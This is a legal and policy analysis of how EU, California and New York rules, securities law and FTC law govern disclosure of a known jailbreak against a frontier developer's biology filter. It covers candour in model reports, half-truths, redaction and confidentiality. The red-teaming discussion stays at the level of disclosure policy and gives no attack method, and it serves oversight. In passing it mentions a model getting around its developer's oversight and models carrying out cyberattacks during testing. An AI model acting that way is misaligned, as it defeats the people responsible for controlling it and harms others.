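Measure 7.3(2) of the code requires a signatory's Model Report to describe "all safety mitigations implemented", how they meet the requirements of Measure 5.1, and "their limitations". Neither state law has such a limitations clause. Measure 9.2 also requires a developer to report safeguard failures that contributed to a serious incident, but the limitations clause applies before release.

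The clause's only example is narrow: training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later instances of that behaviour harder for the developer to identify. Alder could argue from this that "limitations" means the built-in drawbacks of a technique, not a particular jailbreak that got past its filter.

That argument is weak. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on a different commitment, interprets the code through its ordinary meaning, the surrounding text and its purpose. All three count against Alder. In ordinary language, a filter that fails against a known jailbreak has a limitation. The surrounding text refers to Measure 5.1, which names jailbreaking. The chapter's recitals call for an interpretation that helps assess and mitigate systemic risk, which the AI Office can't do well without knowing about the jailbreak.

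Even if Alder won the argument, it would have to report the jailbreak under Measure 7.3(1). That clause covers all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and Appendix 3.3 makes safeguard tests part of the evaluations. Alder must also explain how it ran and scored the tests, and compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full capabilities, so the AI Office can see how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

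Other parts of the report help the AI Office check Alder's account. Measure 7.1 requires Alder to list the topics on which it intends the model to refuse requests, which gives a standard for counting failures. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that such descriptions are meant to help the AI Office assess a signatory's mitigations. Measure 7.4 also requires Alder to include any available reports from independent evaluators, subject to existing confidentiality obligations.

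Alder must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples will usually miss a rare failure. If one in five attempts in a large test succeeded, there is a 67% chance that the samples include a success, but if one in twenty succeeded, the chance is only 23%. The code partly makes up for this by requiring Alder to add any record that materially helps in understanding a risk, and to supply a larger random sample if the AI Office asks.

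The code covers untested conditions less clearly. If Alder has tested its filter only in English, it could argue that this is a gap in its evidence, not a known limitation of the filter. It would still have to describe the tests, and its safety margin would have to allow for the uncertainty. A careful reader could infer from the description that the tests were all in English, but no clause plainly requires Alder to state that it has not tested the filter in other languages.

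The limitations clause also omits security mitigations, the code's term for measures that protect the model's weights from theft or unauthorised access. Measure 7.3(3) requires a developer to describe these measures and explain how they meet its security goal, but not to describe their limitations. This omission matters for misuse because someone who stole the weights could run the model without its filters. The AI Office may still learn of some weaknesses from outside security reviews or from the explanation of the safety margin, which must also consider security mitigations.

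The code doesn't specify how precisely a developer must describe a limitation. GovAI's October 2026 paper *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risks. It recommends that they report evaluations of how well their safeguards perform and how robust those safeguards are against biological misuse. It adds that some of its recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised code.

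As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have issued a template or guidance on the limitations clause. Its October report covers who inside a company is responsible for risk. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published an unofficial framework template that covers what Model Reports contain (METR, 2025), but the template does not bind the AI Office.

### Candour and persuasion in the same report

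In the Model Report, the developer has to be frank about the weaknesses of its safeguards and also persuade the AI Office that the remaining risk is acceptable. These aims conflict. If Alder writes that a jailbreak works one time in five, it gives the AI Office evidence that the filter is not "sufficiently robust", so Alder has a reason to make the weakness sound minor.

Here are two ways Alder could describe the jailbreak:

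> Determined users may occasionally get past our filter. We address this through account monitoring.

> One universal jailbreak gets past our biology filter in about one attempt in five. We accept this because monitoring closes most accounts by the third attempt. If monitoring usually took ten attempts to close an account, we would no longer consider the risk acceptable.

Both passages describe a limitation, so Alder could claim that either one satisfies Measure 7.3(2). But the longer passage is more persuasive if Alder has evidence about its monitoring, because it addresses the failure that the AI Office will find in the test results anyway, while the shorter one leaves unclear what "occasionally" means.

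So a developer loses little by being candid when it has a good reason for accepting the risk. But if Alder doesn't know how quickly its monitoring works, it can't honestly write the longer passage. It should then gather the evidence or delay the release, though it may prefer the vaguer wording if a launch date is approaching. The test results and samples make vague wording riskier for Alder if someone at the AI Office reads them closely enough to notice.

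Safety claims depend on judgements such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that nobody compels developers to disclose these as decisions. This is only partly true of signatories to the code. They must describe how they decided to release the model, and under Measure 10.1 they must keep track of key decisions in case the AI Office asks.

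Her argument about when to stop testing is stronger. A developer that searches for jailbreaks for one week will probably find fewer than one that searches for six weeks, and so have fewer limitations to report. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but the developer need not explain in the Model Report why the testers stopped when they did. The AI Office would therefore have to ask Alder, which found one universal jailbreak, how hard it looked for a second.

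### When a new jailbreak forces an update

Suppose again that a month after release, an outside researcher shows Alder a new universal jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm. Alder probably doesn't have to tell the authorities in California and New York. But Measure 7.6 of the EU code requires Alder to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risk "has been materially undermined".

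A new jailbreak therefore doesn't automatically force an update. The answer depends on what Alder wrote before release:

- If Alder justified the release by saying that testers had found no universal jailbreak, the discovery removes the basis for the decision, and Alder must update the report.
- If Alder disclosed a jailbreak that works one time in five and left a margin up to two in five, another that works one time in five may change little. Alder could reasonably decide that no update is necessary.
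- If the new jailbreak works nine times in ten, it exceeds the margin. One of the conditions that Alder listed under Measure 7.2 has come true, which is the first example of a ground for updating.

If a developer specifies before release the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, it knows when it has to report again. If it describes them vaguely, it could claim that the justification still holds after almost any discovery. The AI Office could respond that new jailbreaks are an obvious way for a filter to fail, so the developer should have listed them among those conditions.

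Measure 7.6 also lists near misses as grounds for an update, and the glossary defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The researcher's demonstration might qualify. Alder would probably reply that nobody came close to building a weapon, and the definition does not specify how close a situation must come to a serious incident to count.

Alder should finish the update within a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem, and then has five business days to give the AI Office access once the update has its internal approvals. If Alder responds by deliberately changing the model and the change triggers an update, it must complete the new assessment and report before releasing the changed version.

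Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, but these updates may not cover the jailbreak. Developers can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities (its behavioural tendencies) and affordances (such as its access to tools) have not changed. A new way to bypass an old filter may change none of these, even though it changes what Alder knows about the risk.

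A shorter gap can occur after release, when the AI Office may have Alder's argument without most of the evidence behind it for up to about three weeks. Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office normally receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security laws require. A developer may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. Until then, an interim report must give the reasons for release and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but it need not include the test results and limitations under Measure 7.3.

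### What the public receives

Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Developers don't have to publish a Model Report summary for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier model that meets the code's criteria for a safe reference.

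Where a summary is necessary, it must include "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment results and of the safety and security mitigations. The measure does not mention limitations. The five things that a disclosure law can require therefore look very different for the two readers:

| What a law can require | What the AI Office receives from a signatory | What the public receives, where publication is necessary |
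|---|---|---|
| Description of the process | The full framework (Measures 1.1 and 1.4) | A summary of the framework |
| Summary of the risk assessment | Risk estimates, with and without safeguards (7.3(1)) | A high-level description of the results |
| Results of safeguard tests | All results relevant to the systemic risks, with methods and samples (7.3(1)) | Nothing specific |
| Known limits | The limitations of all safety mitigations (7.3(2)); untested conditions less clearly | Nothing specific |
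| Reasons for accepting what remains | A detailed justification and the conditions under which it would fail (7.2) | Nothing specific |

If publishing a limitation would help outside researchers or business customers assess or mitigate a systemic risk, including it in the public summary would arguably meet the "necessary" test. The high-level descriptions are also a minimum, so a developer may have to publish more.

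But the drafters required limitations in the Model Report and left them out of the public summary's stated contents. It would be a stretch to read them back in through the word "necessary", and a developer could cite the permission to remove material that weakens its safeguards. Alder could probably publish this:

> We assessed the model for biological, cyber, manipulation and loss-of-control risks and found the remaining risks acceptable. Our safeguards include refusal training, a biology filter and account monitoring. We protect the model's weights with access controls and encryption.

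The summary names the safeguards, and California's law does not expressly require its report to do so. The Californian report may be more useful to the public in other respects. A large developer must publish it for every new frontier model, whether or not anyone considers publication necessary, and must include how far outside evaluators were involved. As Alder reads both sets of rules, neither document has to mention the jailbreak.

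The AI Act separately requires providers to give companies that build products on their models relevant details, such as a model's capabilities and limitations. A company that uses Alder's model in a chemistry tutor could argue that Alder must therefore disclose that its filter fails one time in five against a known attack. Alder could reply that the duty covers the model and not the safeguards around it. The code's limitations clause would not help the customer, since it entitles only the AI Office to this information.

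## When leaving out a known limit becomes a misleading statement

Even if no reporting rule requires Alder to publish the jailbreak, Alder still has to publish something about the model, and California and New York both ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A true statement can mislead if it leaves out a fact that would change how people understand it. These bans might therefore require Alder to disclose the jailbreak, depending on what else it has published.

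### What the ban covers

California's ban is in section 22757.12(e) of the act, which appears in full in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The matching clause in New York's amended act, section 1421(4) of the New York State Senate bill, uses almost the same words. The ban has three elements and an exception:

- The developer must have made a statement. Neither act defines the word or limits it to the documents that developers have to publish, so it presumably covers blog posts, sales brochures and interviews too.
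- The statement must be about catastrophic risk from the developer's frontier models, or about how the developer manages that risk. A claim about a biological weapons filter qualifies, but a claim about a harassment filter normally doesn't. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their framework.
- The statement must be "materially false or misleading". The acts don't define "materially". In US securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and a court could ask the same about a customer, a researcher or an official.
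- The ban does not apply if the developer made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. The developer needs both.

The state does not have to show that anyone relied on the statement, that anyone was harmed, or that the developer meant to mislead. The developer's state of mind does matter to the exception.

The exception is hard to use for a known limit because the developer knows about it, though not everyone in the company may. Suppose Alder's press officer hasn't heard about the contractor's jailbreak and writes that nobody has broken the biology filter. The press officer is sincere, but publishing that claim without asking the people who tested the filter was hardly reasonable. A court might also treat the testers' knowledge as Alder's own and find that the company lacked good faith.

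The exception applies more easily to limits that the developer has not found. If testers attack the filter for six weeks without success, Alder can say so. If a researcher breaks the filter a month later, the earlier statement does not become unlawful, but Alder would be unwise to repeat it.

Neither act specifies who must prove good faith and reasonableness. Courts usually expect the party relying on an exception to prove it, so Alder would probably have to show what it knew and why its belief was reasonable.

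If a developer's commitment really has two plausible meanings and the developer kept to one of them, it can more easily argue that its claim of compliance was reasonable. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards that its framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company denied any violation but called the framework's wording "ambiguous".

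The ban applies to every frontier developer, but the acts' civil penalties apply only to large ones. If a frontier developer with $400 million in group revenue lies about its weapons filter, it breaks the law but owes no penalty under either act. Both acts leave other laws in force, so California's Attorney General might still sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which treats the breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice. The developer would probably answer that the Legislature deliberately exempted smaller companies from penalties.

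### The word "omissions" in New York's earlier text

Section 1421(5) of the RAISE Senate bill, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, prohibited large developers from knowingly making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or regarding the documents the bill required. The amended act does not use the word "omissions".

New York's amended ban no longer mentions omissions, so a developer could argue that lawmakers deliberately stopped treating them as violations. The change does support the narrower conclusion that if a developer has published nothing about a safeguard, its silence alone probably doesn't break the ban.

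The amended act no longer mentions "omissions", but this doesn't prove that developers may now publish half-truths, because the act still bans misleading statements. The change is also weak evidence of what the lawmakers intended, because they repealed the whole article and replaced it with one modelled on California's, rather than deleting that one word. "Omissions" may have disappeared simply because California's act doesn't use it.

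The earlier ban also covered only some omissions. The phrase "materially misleading" may have applied to omissions as well as statements, in which case a developer could still leave out a fact if nobody was misled. The omission also had to be knowing and concern a required document. The June text did not require a report on each model, so a blog post praising a new model's filter might have fallen outside the ban.

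The amended act covers that blog post. It also applies to smaller developers, and to careless statements as well as knowing ones. The new ban is in most respects stricter for a developer that talks about its safeguards, but weaker against one that says nothing.

### Half-truths, opinions and silence in securities law

US securities law has the most developed rules on when an omission is unlawful, because companies that sell shares have strong reasons to omit bad news. Two Supreme Court decisions are relevant to the AI statutes.

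*Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024) concerned a company's silence about a coming regulation. A Macquarie subsidiary stored fuel oil, including a high-sulphur kind that many ships burned. An international rule would sharply limit sulphur in shipping fuel from 2020, but Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its public filings. When it later announced that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), which bans untrue statements and also bans omitting facts needed to keep the "statements made" from being misleading.

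The Court unanimously held that a pure omission does not violate that rule. In a pure omission, the speaker says nothing on the matter, in circumstances that give the silence no particular meaning. A half-truth is a statement that is true as far as it goes but leaves out a critical qualification. In the Court's example, a child who eats a whole cake and doesn't tell his parents has made a pure omission, while one who tells them he had dessert has told a half-truth.

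A separate regulation required Macquarie to report known trends that could affect its business, so Moab argued that investors might have taken the company's silence to mean there were none. The Court rejected this argument because it would have turned a ban on misleading statements into a general duty to disclose. The Securities and Exchange Commission could still enforce the reporting regulation directly.

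*Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) concerned statements of opinion. Omnicare supplied medicines to nursing homes. Before selling shares to the public, it filed a registration statement in which it wrote that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Investors sued under section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers false statements and misleading omissions in registration statements.

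The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can still mislead by omission, because readers of a formal document expect the writer to have some basis for it. A company that says it believes its conduct is lawful misleads readers about that basis if it hasn't consulted a lawyer or knows that the government disagrees.

The company does not have to disclose every fact that points the other way. In the Court's example, six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer has doubts. The company may state its opinion without mentioning the junior lawyer, because readers know that opinions often involve weighing conflicting evidence. Whether an omission is misleading also depends on context, including any hedges in the document and the customs of the industry.

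### Whether courts would apply these rules to the AI statutes

Neither decision binds a state court interpreting a state AI law. Both securities provisions expressly mention omissions, while the AI statutes mention only false or misleading statements. A developer could argue that lawmakers who wanted to prohibit half-truths would have copied the securities wording.

This argument makes the word "misleading" nearly redundant, because a literally true statement usually misleads people through what the speaker has left out. California law also treated half-truths as deceit long before SB 53. Section 1710 of its Civil Code defines deceit to include giving someone facts that are likely to mislead because another fact is missing. A California court could reach the same result as *Omnicare* without citing a securities case, and the direction to construe SB 53 liberally would support that result.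 A New York court could rely only on the word "misleading".

The rule that silence alone is not a misleading statement should apply even more readily to the AI statutes. The Court in *Macquarie* relied on text that makes liability depend on a statement, and both AI statutes do the same. If a federal rule that mentions omissions does not cover pure omissions, it's hard to see why a state clause that doesn't mention omissions would.

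Courts may be more cautious here than in securities cases about who counts as a reasonable reader. Investors read filings closely and have money at stake, while readers of a transparency report range from security researchers, who assume every filter sometimes fails, to members of the public, who may not. The acts also cover comments in a public debate, so a court worried about free speech might give developers more room to express opinions than securities law gives companies.

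The securities rules can apply directly to developers that sell shares to the public. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups brought against several developers in November, cites an amended registration statement that Anthropic filed on 10 November. According to the complaint, Anthropic warned in that statement that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. If a registration statement also contains an opinion that the company's safeguards are adequate, investors can challenge that opinion under *Omnicare*.

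California's courts may also consider misleading safeguard claims under older state law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company misled the public by repeatedly promising appropriate safeguards while failing to follow its own policies. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance provision, not SB 53. The case arose from cyberattacks by models during testing rather than misuse by customers. Even so, a ruling on OpenAI's promises would help show how much a developer can leave out when it reassures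 the public.

### Three ways to describe a broken filter

Alder released its model despite a universal jailbreak that works one time in five, because it was relying on account monitoring. It could now publish "our safeguards are adequate" or "we tested our safeguards extensively", or it could leave the safeguards out.

Two laws besides the state acts could apply. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The commission treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and it doesn't have to prove intent. The privacy group EPIC has already invoked Section 5 against a frontier developer, asking the commission in *In re OpenAI* (2024) to investigate the company for unfair and deceptive practices.

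Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models for intentionally or negligently supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". Article 91 requires the Commission to warn of these fines when it formally requests information, so the rule clearly covers answers to such requests. It's less clear whether the rule covers a Model Report that a developer sends without a formal request, and it does not appear to cover public statements.

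These are the likely results, on the assumption that the Commission has asked Alder to describe the filter's weaknesses:

| What Alder publishes, or sends to the Commission | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Section 5 of the FTC Act | EU rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our safeguards are adequate" | Lawful if the committee had good evidence about monitoring; otherwise probably misleading | Alder needs a reasonable basis for the claim | Incomplete |
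| "We tested our safeguards extensively" | Probably misleading | Probably deceptive if it matters to customers | Incomplete, and probably misleading |
| No mention | Not covered by the ban | Probably not deceptive | Incomplete |

#### "Our safeguards are adequate"

This is an opinion, and Alder's committee may sincerely hold it. Alder might also call it puffery, meaning praise too vague for anyone to rely on. That defence may work for a slogan on a website, but it is weaker for a transparency report, where readers expect a considered judgement.

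Under the approach in *Omnicare*, the answer depends on what the committee knew. If it had data showing that monitoring closes most abusive accounts by the third attempt, Alder can probably state its conclusion without mentioning the jailbreak, because the committee weighed that contrary evidence against good supporting evidence. If the committee had no data and only hoped that monitoring would work, the sentence misleads readers about the basis for the opinion. The good-faith exception wouldn't help much, since hope is not a reasonable ground for telling the public that a weapons safeguard is adequate.

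The commission would ask a similar question under section 5, because it expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims in their marketing. But it would also have to show that the claim mattered to customers. Most people at risk from a biological weapon are not deciding which chatbot to use. A business that builds a chemistry tutor on Alder's model is a customer with a more obvious interest in whether the filter works.

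#### "We tested our safeguards extensively"

This sentence is literally true, but it will probably cause Alder the most trouble. Most readers will assume the safeguards did reasonably well in the tests. If a car maker wrote that it had tested its brakes extensively, few buyers would guess that the brakes had failed one time in five.

Alder could reply that the sentence describes only its effort, and that experts expect testers to find weaknesses. A court might accept this if the report were written for security researchers, or if the next sentence said that some attacks had succeeded. Otherwise, the sentence looks like a half-truth. Alder would also find it hard to claim good faith, because it chose to mention the tests and leave out their most important result.

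The outcome would change if Alder had fixed the filter and confirmed that the jailbreak no longer worked. The old failure would then have little bearing on the model customers use, and leaving it out would probably not be material.

#### No mention at all

If Alder publishes nothing about its safeguards, the state ban doesn't apply because Alder has made no statement. Section 5 is slightly broader, because the commission can challenge a practice as unfair even if it isn't deceptive. In *International Harvester* (1984), a tractor maker had not adequately warned farmers that hot fuel could spurt from the tank when they removed the cap. The commission found the company's silence unfair but not deceptive. To make the same finding against Alder, the commission would have to show that Alder's silence was likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid. That would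 be difficult while the jailbreak has hurt nobody.

Of these provisions, only the EU rule expressly covers incomplete information. If the Commission asks Alder to list the filter's weaknesses and Alder leaves out the jailbreak, its answer is incomplete even if every sentence in it is true. The rule applies only when the Commission asks for information, and a question about the model's training data would not require Alder to mention its filter.

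It is hard to stay completely silent about a limit in a document that has to cover the surrounding subject. Alder said in its short Californian report that it had applied its safeguards and that its committee had "reviewed their adequacy before release". Readers will correctly infer that the committee was satisfied. That sentence is probably safe if the committee had good evidence for its decision.

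Another sentence in the same report is riskier. Alder wrote that its staff "carried out these assessments without third-party evaluators". This is true on Alder's narrow reading of "assessments", but an ordinary reader would conclude that no outsider had tested anything, when an outsider had found the universal jailbreak. Alder could avoid the problem by adding that a contractor had tested the filter, though it would then have to decide what to say about the result.

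Birch's framework makes safeguard tests part of its risk assessment. If Birch leaves the test results out of its transparency report, it has failed to publish one that complies with the act. The state can penalise that failure without proving that anyone was misled.

### Whether the ban teaches developers to say less

A ban on misleading statements may make developers say less. A reader raised this objection in a comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a forum summary of the act. The reader argued that if anything a company says about catastrophic risk might turn out to be misleading, its safest course is to avoid the subject, especially when its views differ from what most people currently believe.

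The summary's author replied that developers have the good-faith exception, and guessed that the state would struggle to prove bad faith in court. That may overstate the protection if developers have to prove the exception themselves. The author added that developers can't avoid the subject entirely because the act requires them to publish risk summaries. The reader answered that the incentive still applies to podcasts and blog posts, which no reporting rule covers.

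The author is right that a required field stops a developer from staying silent, but only about the matter the field names. Neither act has a field for known limits, so a developer in Alder's position can fill in every field and still say nothing about its filter, the subject where the objection matters most.

The ban also affects some kinds of disclosure more than others. Suppose Alder is considering four versions of its report:

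1. It does not mention the filter.
2. It says that the filter is adequate.
3. It says that the filter stopped 95% of harmful requests in a standard test.
4. It gives the 95% figure and adds that a known jailbreak works one time in five.

The ban does not apply to the first version. The fourth carries little risk under the ban, because if the jailbreak later turns out to work two times in five, Alder can point to its tests and rely on the good-faith exception. The risk lies in the second and third versions. The third contains more information than the first two, but its precise figure gives readers more reason to trust the filter, so leaving out the jailbreak becomes a more serious half-truth. A cautious lawyer would tell Alder either to add the jailbreak or to delete the figure, and deleting is easier.

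Losing the third version is worse for readers than losing the second, because outside researchers can question even an incomplete test result. Readers lose little without the second, since they cannot check a bare claim of adequacy.

Alder may also avoid the fourth version for reasons unrelated to the ban. A frank account of a weakness can help attackers, worry customers and give opponents evidence for other lawsuits. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs quote warnings by executives of the companies they are suing, including a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is about a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly". Repealing the false-statement clauses would not remove that risk.

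But repeal would make it safer to publish "we tested our safeguards extensively" about a filter that testers had broken. Keeping the ban and adding a field for safeguard failures would answer the objection more directly, because Alder could no longer avoid the risk of a half-truth by deleting the figure.

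## What developers may withhold from the public

Both state acts already let developers redact sensitive passages. If transparency reports had a field for safeguard failures, developers would object that some failures are too dangerous to publish, and they could redact those. But neither act requires them to show the redacted text to a regulator, so people outside the company might never see it.

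### The redaction clauses

California's clause, section 22757.12(f) of the act in the California Legislature's text, covers every document that a frontier developer publishes to comply with the section, including its framework and transparency reports. New York's clause, section 1421(5) of the New York State Senate bill, is almost identical. A developer may make redactions that are "necessary" for any of these purposes:

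- To protect its trade secrets. The design of a filter could qualify, because a competitor could copy it. A failure rate is a weaker candidate if the developer mainly wants to avoid embarrassment.
- To protect its own cybersecurity. This suits details of how the developer guards its servers and model weights. It suits a jailbreak less well, because a user who gets a forbidden answer has not broken into the developer's systems.
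- To protect public safety. This is the most natural ground for hiding the method behind a weapons jailbreak.
- To protect the national security of the United States. An example might be a test that drew on classified knowledge of nuclear weapons.
- To comply with federal or state law. A privacy law might stop the developer from naming a user whose account it suspended.

A developer decides which redactions are necessary and doesn't need approval in advance. The Attorney General can later argue that the developer redacted too much and so failed to publish a compliant document.

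The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. Suppose Alder had written a paragraph about the contractor's jailbreak and then blacked it out. Its note to readers could be:

> [Redacted: how a contractor got past our biology filter. Publishing the method would endanger public safety.]

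Even with the paragraph hidden, readers would learn that an outsider had broken the filter, a fact Alder's actual report left out. Alder might prefer a vaguer note, such as "Redacted: safeguard information", and argue that even admitting the failure would help attackers. Alder could make that argument under the exception, but it is weak if attackers could do little with the admission.

Neither act specifies when the five years begin, and neither gives a regulator an express right to see the retained text. The Attorney General would presumably have to ask for it, use general investigative powers or sue. In 2024, the California Legislature passed a stronger rule in SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers to give the Attorney General access to their unredacted safety protocols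 and to keep those protocols for as long as the model was available, plus five years.

### Limits that leave no trace

A developer can only redact text that it has put in the document. If it redacts a paragraph about a jailbreak, it must tell readers that something is missing, give a reason and keep the original text. None of these duties apply if it deletes the paragraph before publication, which is lawful as long as no clause required the paragraph and the remaining text does not mislead anyone. A company that wants to keep a weakness secret therefore has little reason to use the redaction clause.

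Birch has less freedom, because it must summarise the results of its safeguard tests. But it can write a summary general enough to contain nothing sensitive. For example, it could write "Testers got past our biological weapons filter twice", which needs no redaction. If that sentence summarises a sixty-page test report, the redaction clause does not require Birch to keep the report, because summarising is not redacting.

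A report without redactions may therefore be complete, or its author may have left out everything sensitive. A reader can't tell which.

The EU code avoids part of this problem by requiring signatories to keep records regardless of what they publish. Under Measure 10.1 of the code by Samwald and colleagues, a signatory must keep a detailed description of its evaluations, their results and its safety mitigations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The AI Office can ask for it at any time.

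### Confidential summaries in California and New York

California and New York each have a confidential channel for reporting other information. Large frontier developers must send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the *internal* use of their models. These summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to a new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York.

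The acts do not define internal use, but they mention one example, a model that gets around its developer's oversight. A developer's employees may also work with versions of a model that have no filters, so a summary might discuss misuse by an insider. The risk that a customer will jailbreak the released model does not come from internal use, so Alder could send both states an excellent summary every quarter without mentioning its biology filter.

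The two channels also differ from each other:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| How often developers report | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the office agrees to |
| Who may read the summaries | Staff with a specific need to know | Staff authorised to know |
| Whether the office may pass them on | The act expressly allows this for incident and whistleblower reports, but does not mention the summaries | Yes, to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the Attorney General |
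| Whether the public can request them | No | No |

California exempts the summaries, reports of critical safety incidents, and whistleblower reports from its Public Records Act. The state constitution requires lawmakers to justify such limits on public access, so the Legislature added a finding that these documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

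New York exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its freedom of information law, but the bill as printed in January 2026 appears to cite the wrong section for the summaries. It exempts those submitted under section 1421, while the duty to submit them is in section 1422. A journalist could therefore argue that the summaries are not exempt. A court would probably treat the citation as a drafting error, since the bill also requires the office to protect the summaries from unauthorised access.

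New York's office could presumably use its rulemaking power to ask for unredacted copies, since the bill mentions having developers send the office their frameworks. Until it does, neither state has a regular way to learn what developers have redacted.

### Confidentiality of the EU Model Report

Signatories to the EU code send the AI Office their Model Reports almost unredacted, but the public gets at most a summary. Article 55(3) of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, protects the full reports by applying Article 78's confidentiality rules to everything providers submit under Article 55, including trade secrets. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, from the Act's preamble, adds public and national security to the interests that authorities should protect.

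In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci (2025) argues that these rules favour companies too much. He says the Act fails to separate publication from confidential disclosure to a regulator, so a company can use fear of publication to resist confidential disclosure. He adds that companies can claim secrecy with little evidence, while authorities have to justify their requests. He would give a company 30 days to substantiate its claim. If the company didn't justify it adequately, the regulator would automatically get access in a secure environment.

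Gauci's criticism has less force for signatories, which have already promised to hand over the report, than for a company like Meta, which has not signed. He also cites *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a February 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about a person who wanted an explanation of an automated credit decision. The Court held that an authority or court, not the company, had to decide whether trade secrets outweighed that person's rights. The judgment concerns data protection, but the redaction clauses in California and New York lack a similar outside check. The developer first decides what to redact, and nobody else routinely sees enough to question that decision.

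The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets rules for cases in which the Commission may fine a developer. The Commission can require the developer to justify each claim of secrecy, supply a redacted version and briefly describe each redaction. If the developer doesn't respond, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It may also disclose confidential information if there is an overriding interest, after giving the developer a week to object. The state acts also require developers to describe redactions, but under the regulation the Commission already holds the full text and can reject the secrecy claim. These rules cover only documents that the Commission obtains for such a case, so they do not make ordinary Model Reports public.

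A journalist could still ask the Commission for Alder's Model Report under the EU's general law on access to documents. A recent dispute suggests how the Commission might respond. In September 2023 a journalist requested the first risk report that the social media platform X had submitted under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission refused. It eventually relied on a general presumption that disclosure would harm X's commercial interests and the Commission's own investigation, so it did not assess the report individually.

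The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) found that the refusal was maladministration. The Commission had argued that it could not judge what was commercially sensitive, and that wanting to scrutinise a platform's compliance was a private interest. The Ombudsman rejected both arguments, holding that the Commission must form its own view of what is sensitive and that the public has an interest in timely information about the risks of such platforms. Her findings are not legally binding, as MLex's *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital law* (2026) noted.

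The journalist asking for Alder's report would have a weaker case, because Alder could expect the whole document to stay secret. The code requires no more than a public summary, whereas the Digital Services Act requires platforms such as X to publish their risk reports. The Ombudsman's reasoning about the public interest would still help the journalist argue for releasing harmless parts, such as a sentence recording that testers had broken the filter.

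### Whether a published weakness helps attackers

Developers have a serious security reason to keep weaknesses secret. A company that publishes a weakness cannot control who reads about it, and with biological weapons, one capable reader could be enough to cause harm. The weakness may also have no complete fix. Alder adjusted its filter, but the jailbreak still works one time in five.

Even a report that describes no method can help an attacker choose a target. For example, one of five developers with similarly capable models might report that testers broke its filter in two hours, while the other four report no successful attacks. An attacker choosing at random would start with the weak model one time in five, but one who has read the reports would start there every time. If the attacker would have given up on each of the other models after two hours, the reports save only eight hours at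 most. If the break took 200 hours and the attacker would likewise have given up on each of the others after 200 hours, the reports save up to 800 hours, but a figure of 200 hours may persuade many attackers not to try.

Other facts about a break help attackers much less. An attacker who already knows the jailbreak will discover its success rate after a few attempts, and one who doesn't can do little with the fact that it works one time in five. Customers and researchers don't intend to attack the filter, so they can learn how weak it is only if somebody tells them.

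Secrecy also creates security risks. If Alder keeps the jailbreak to itself, a competitor whose filter has the same flaw won't know to fix it, and a business that builds on Alder's model won't know to add its own check.

### How software companies handle the same problem

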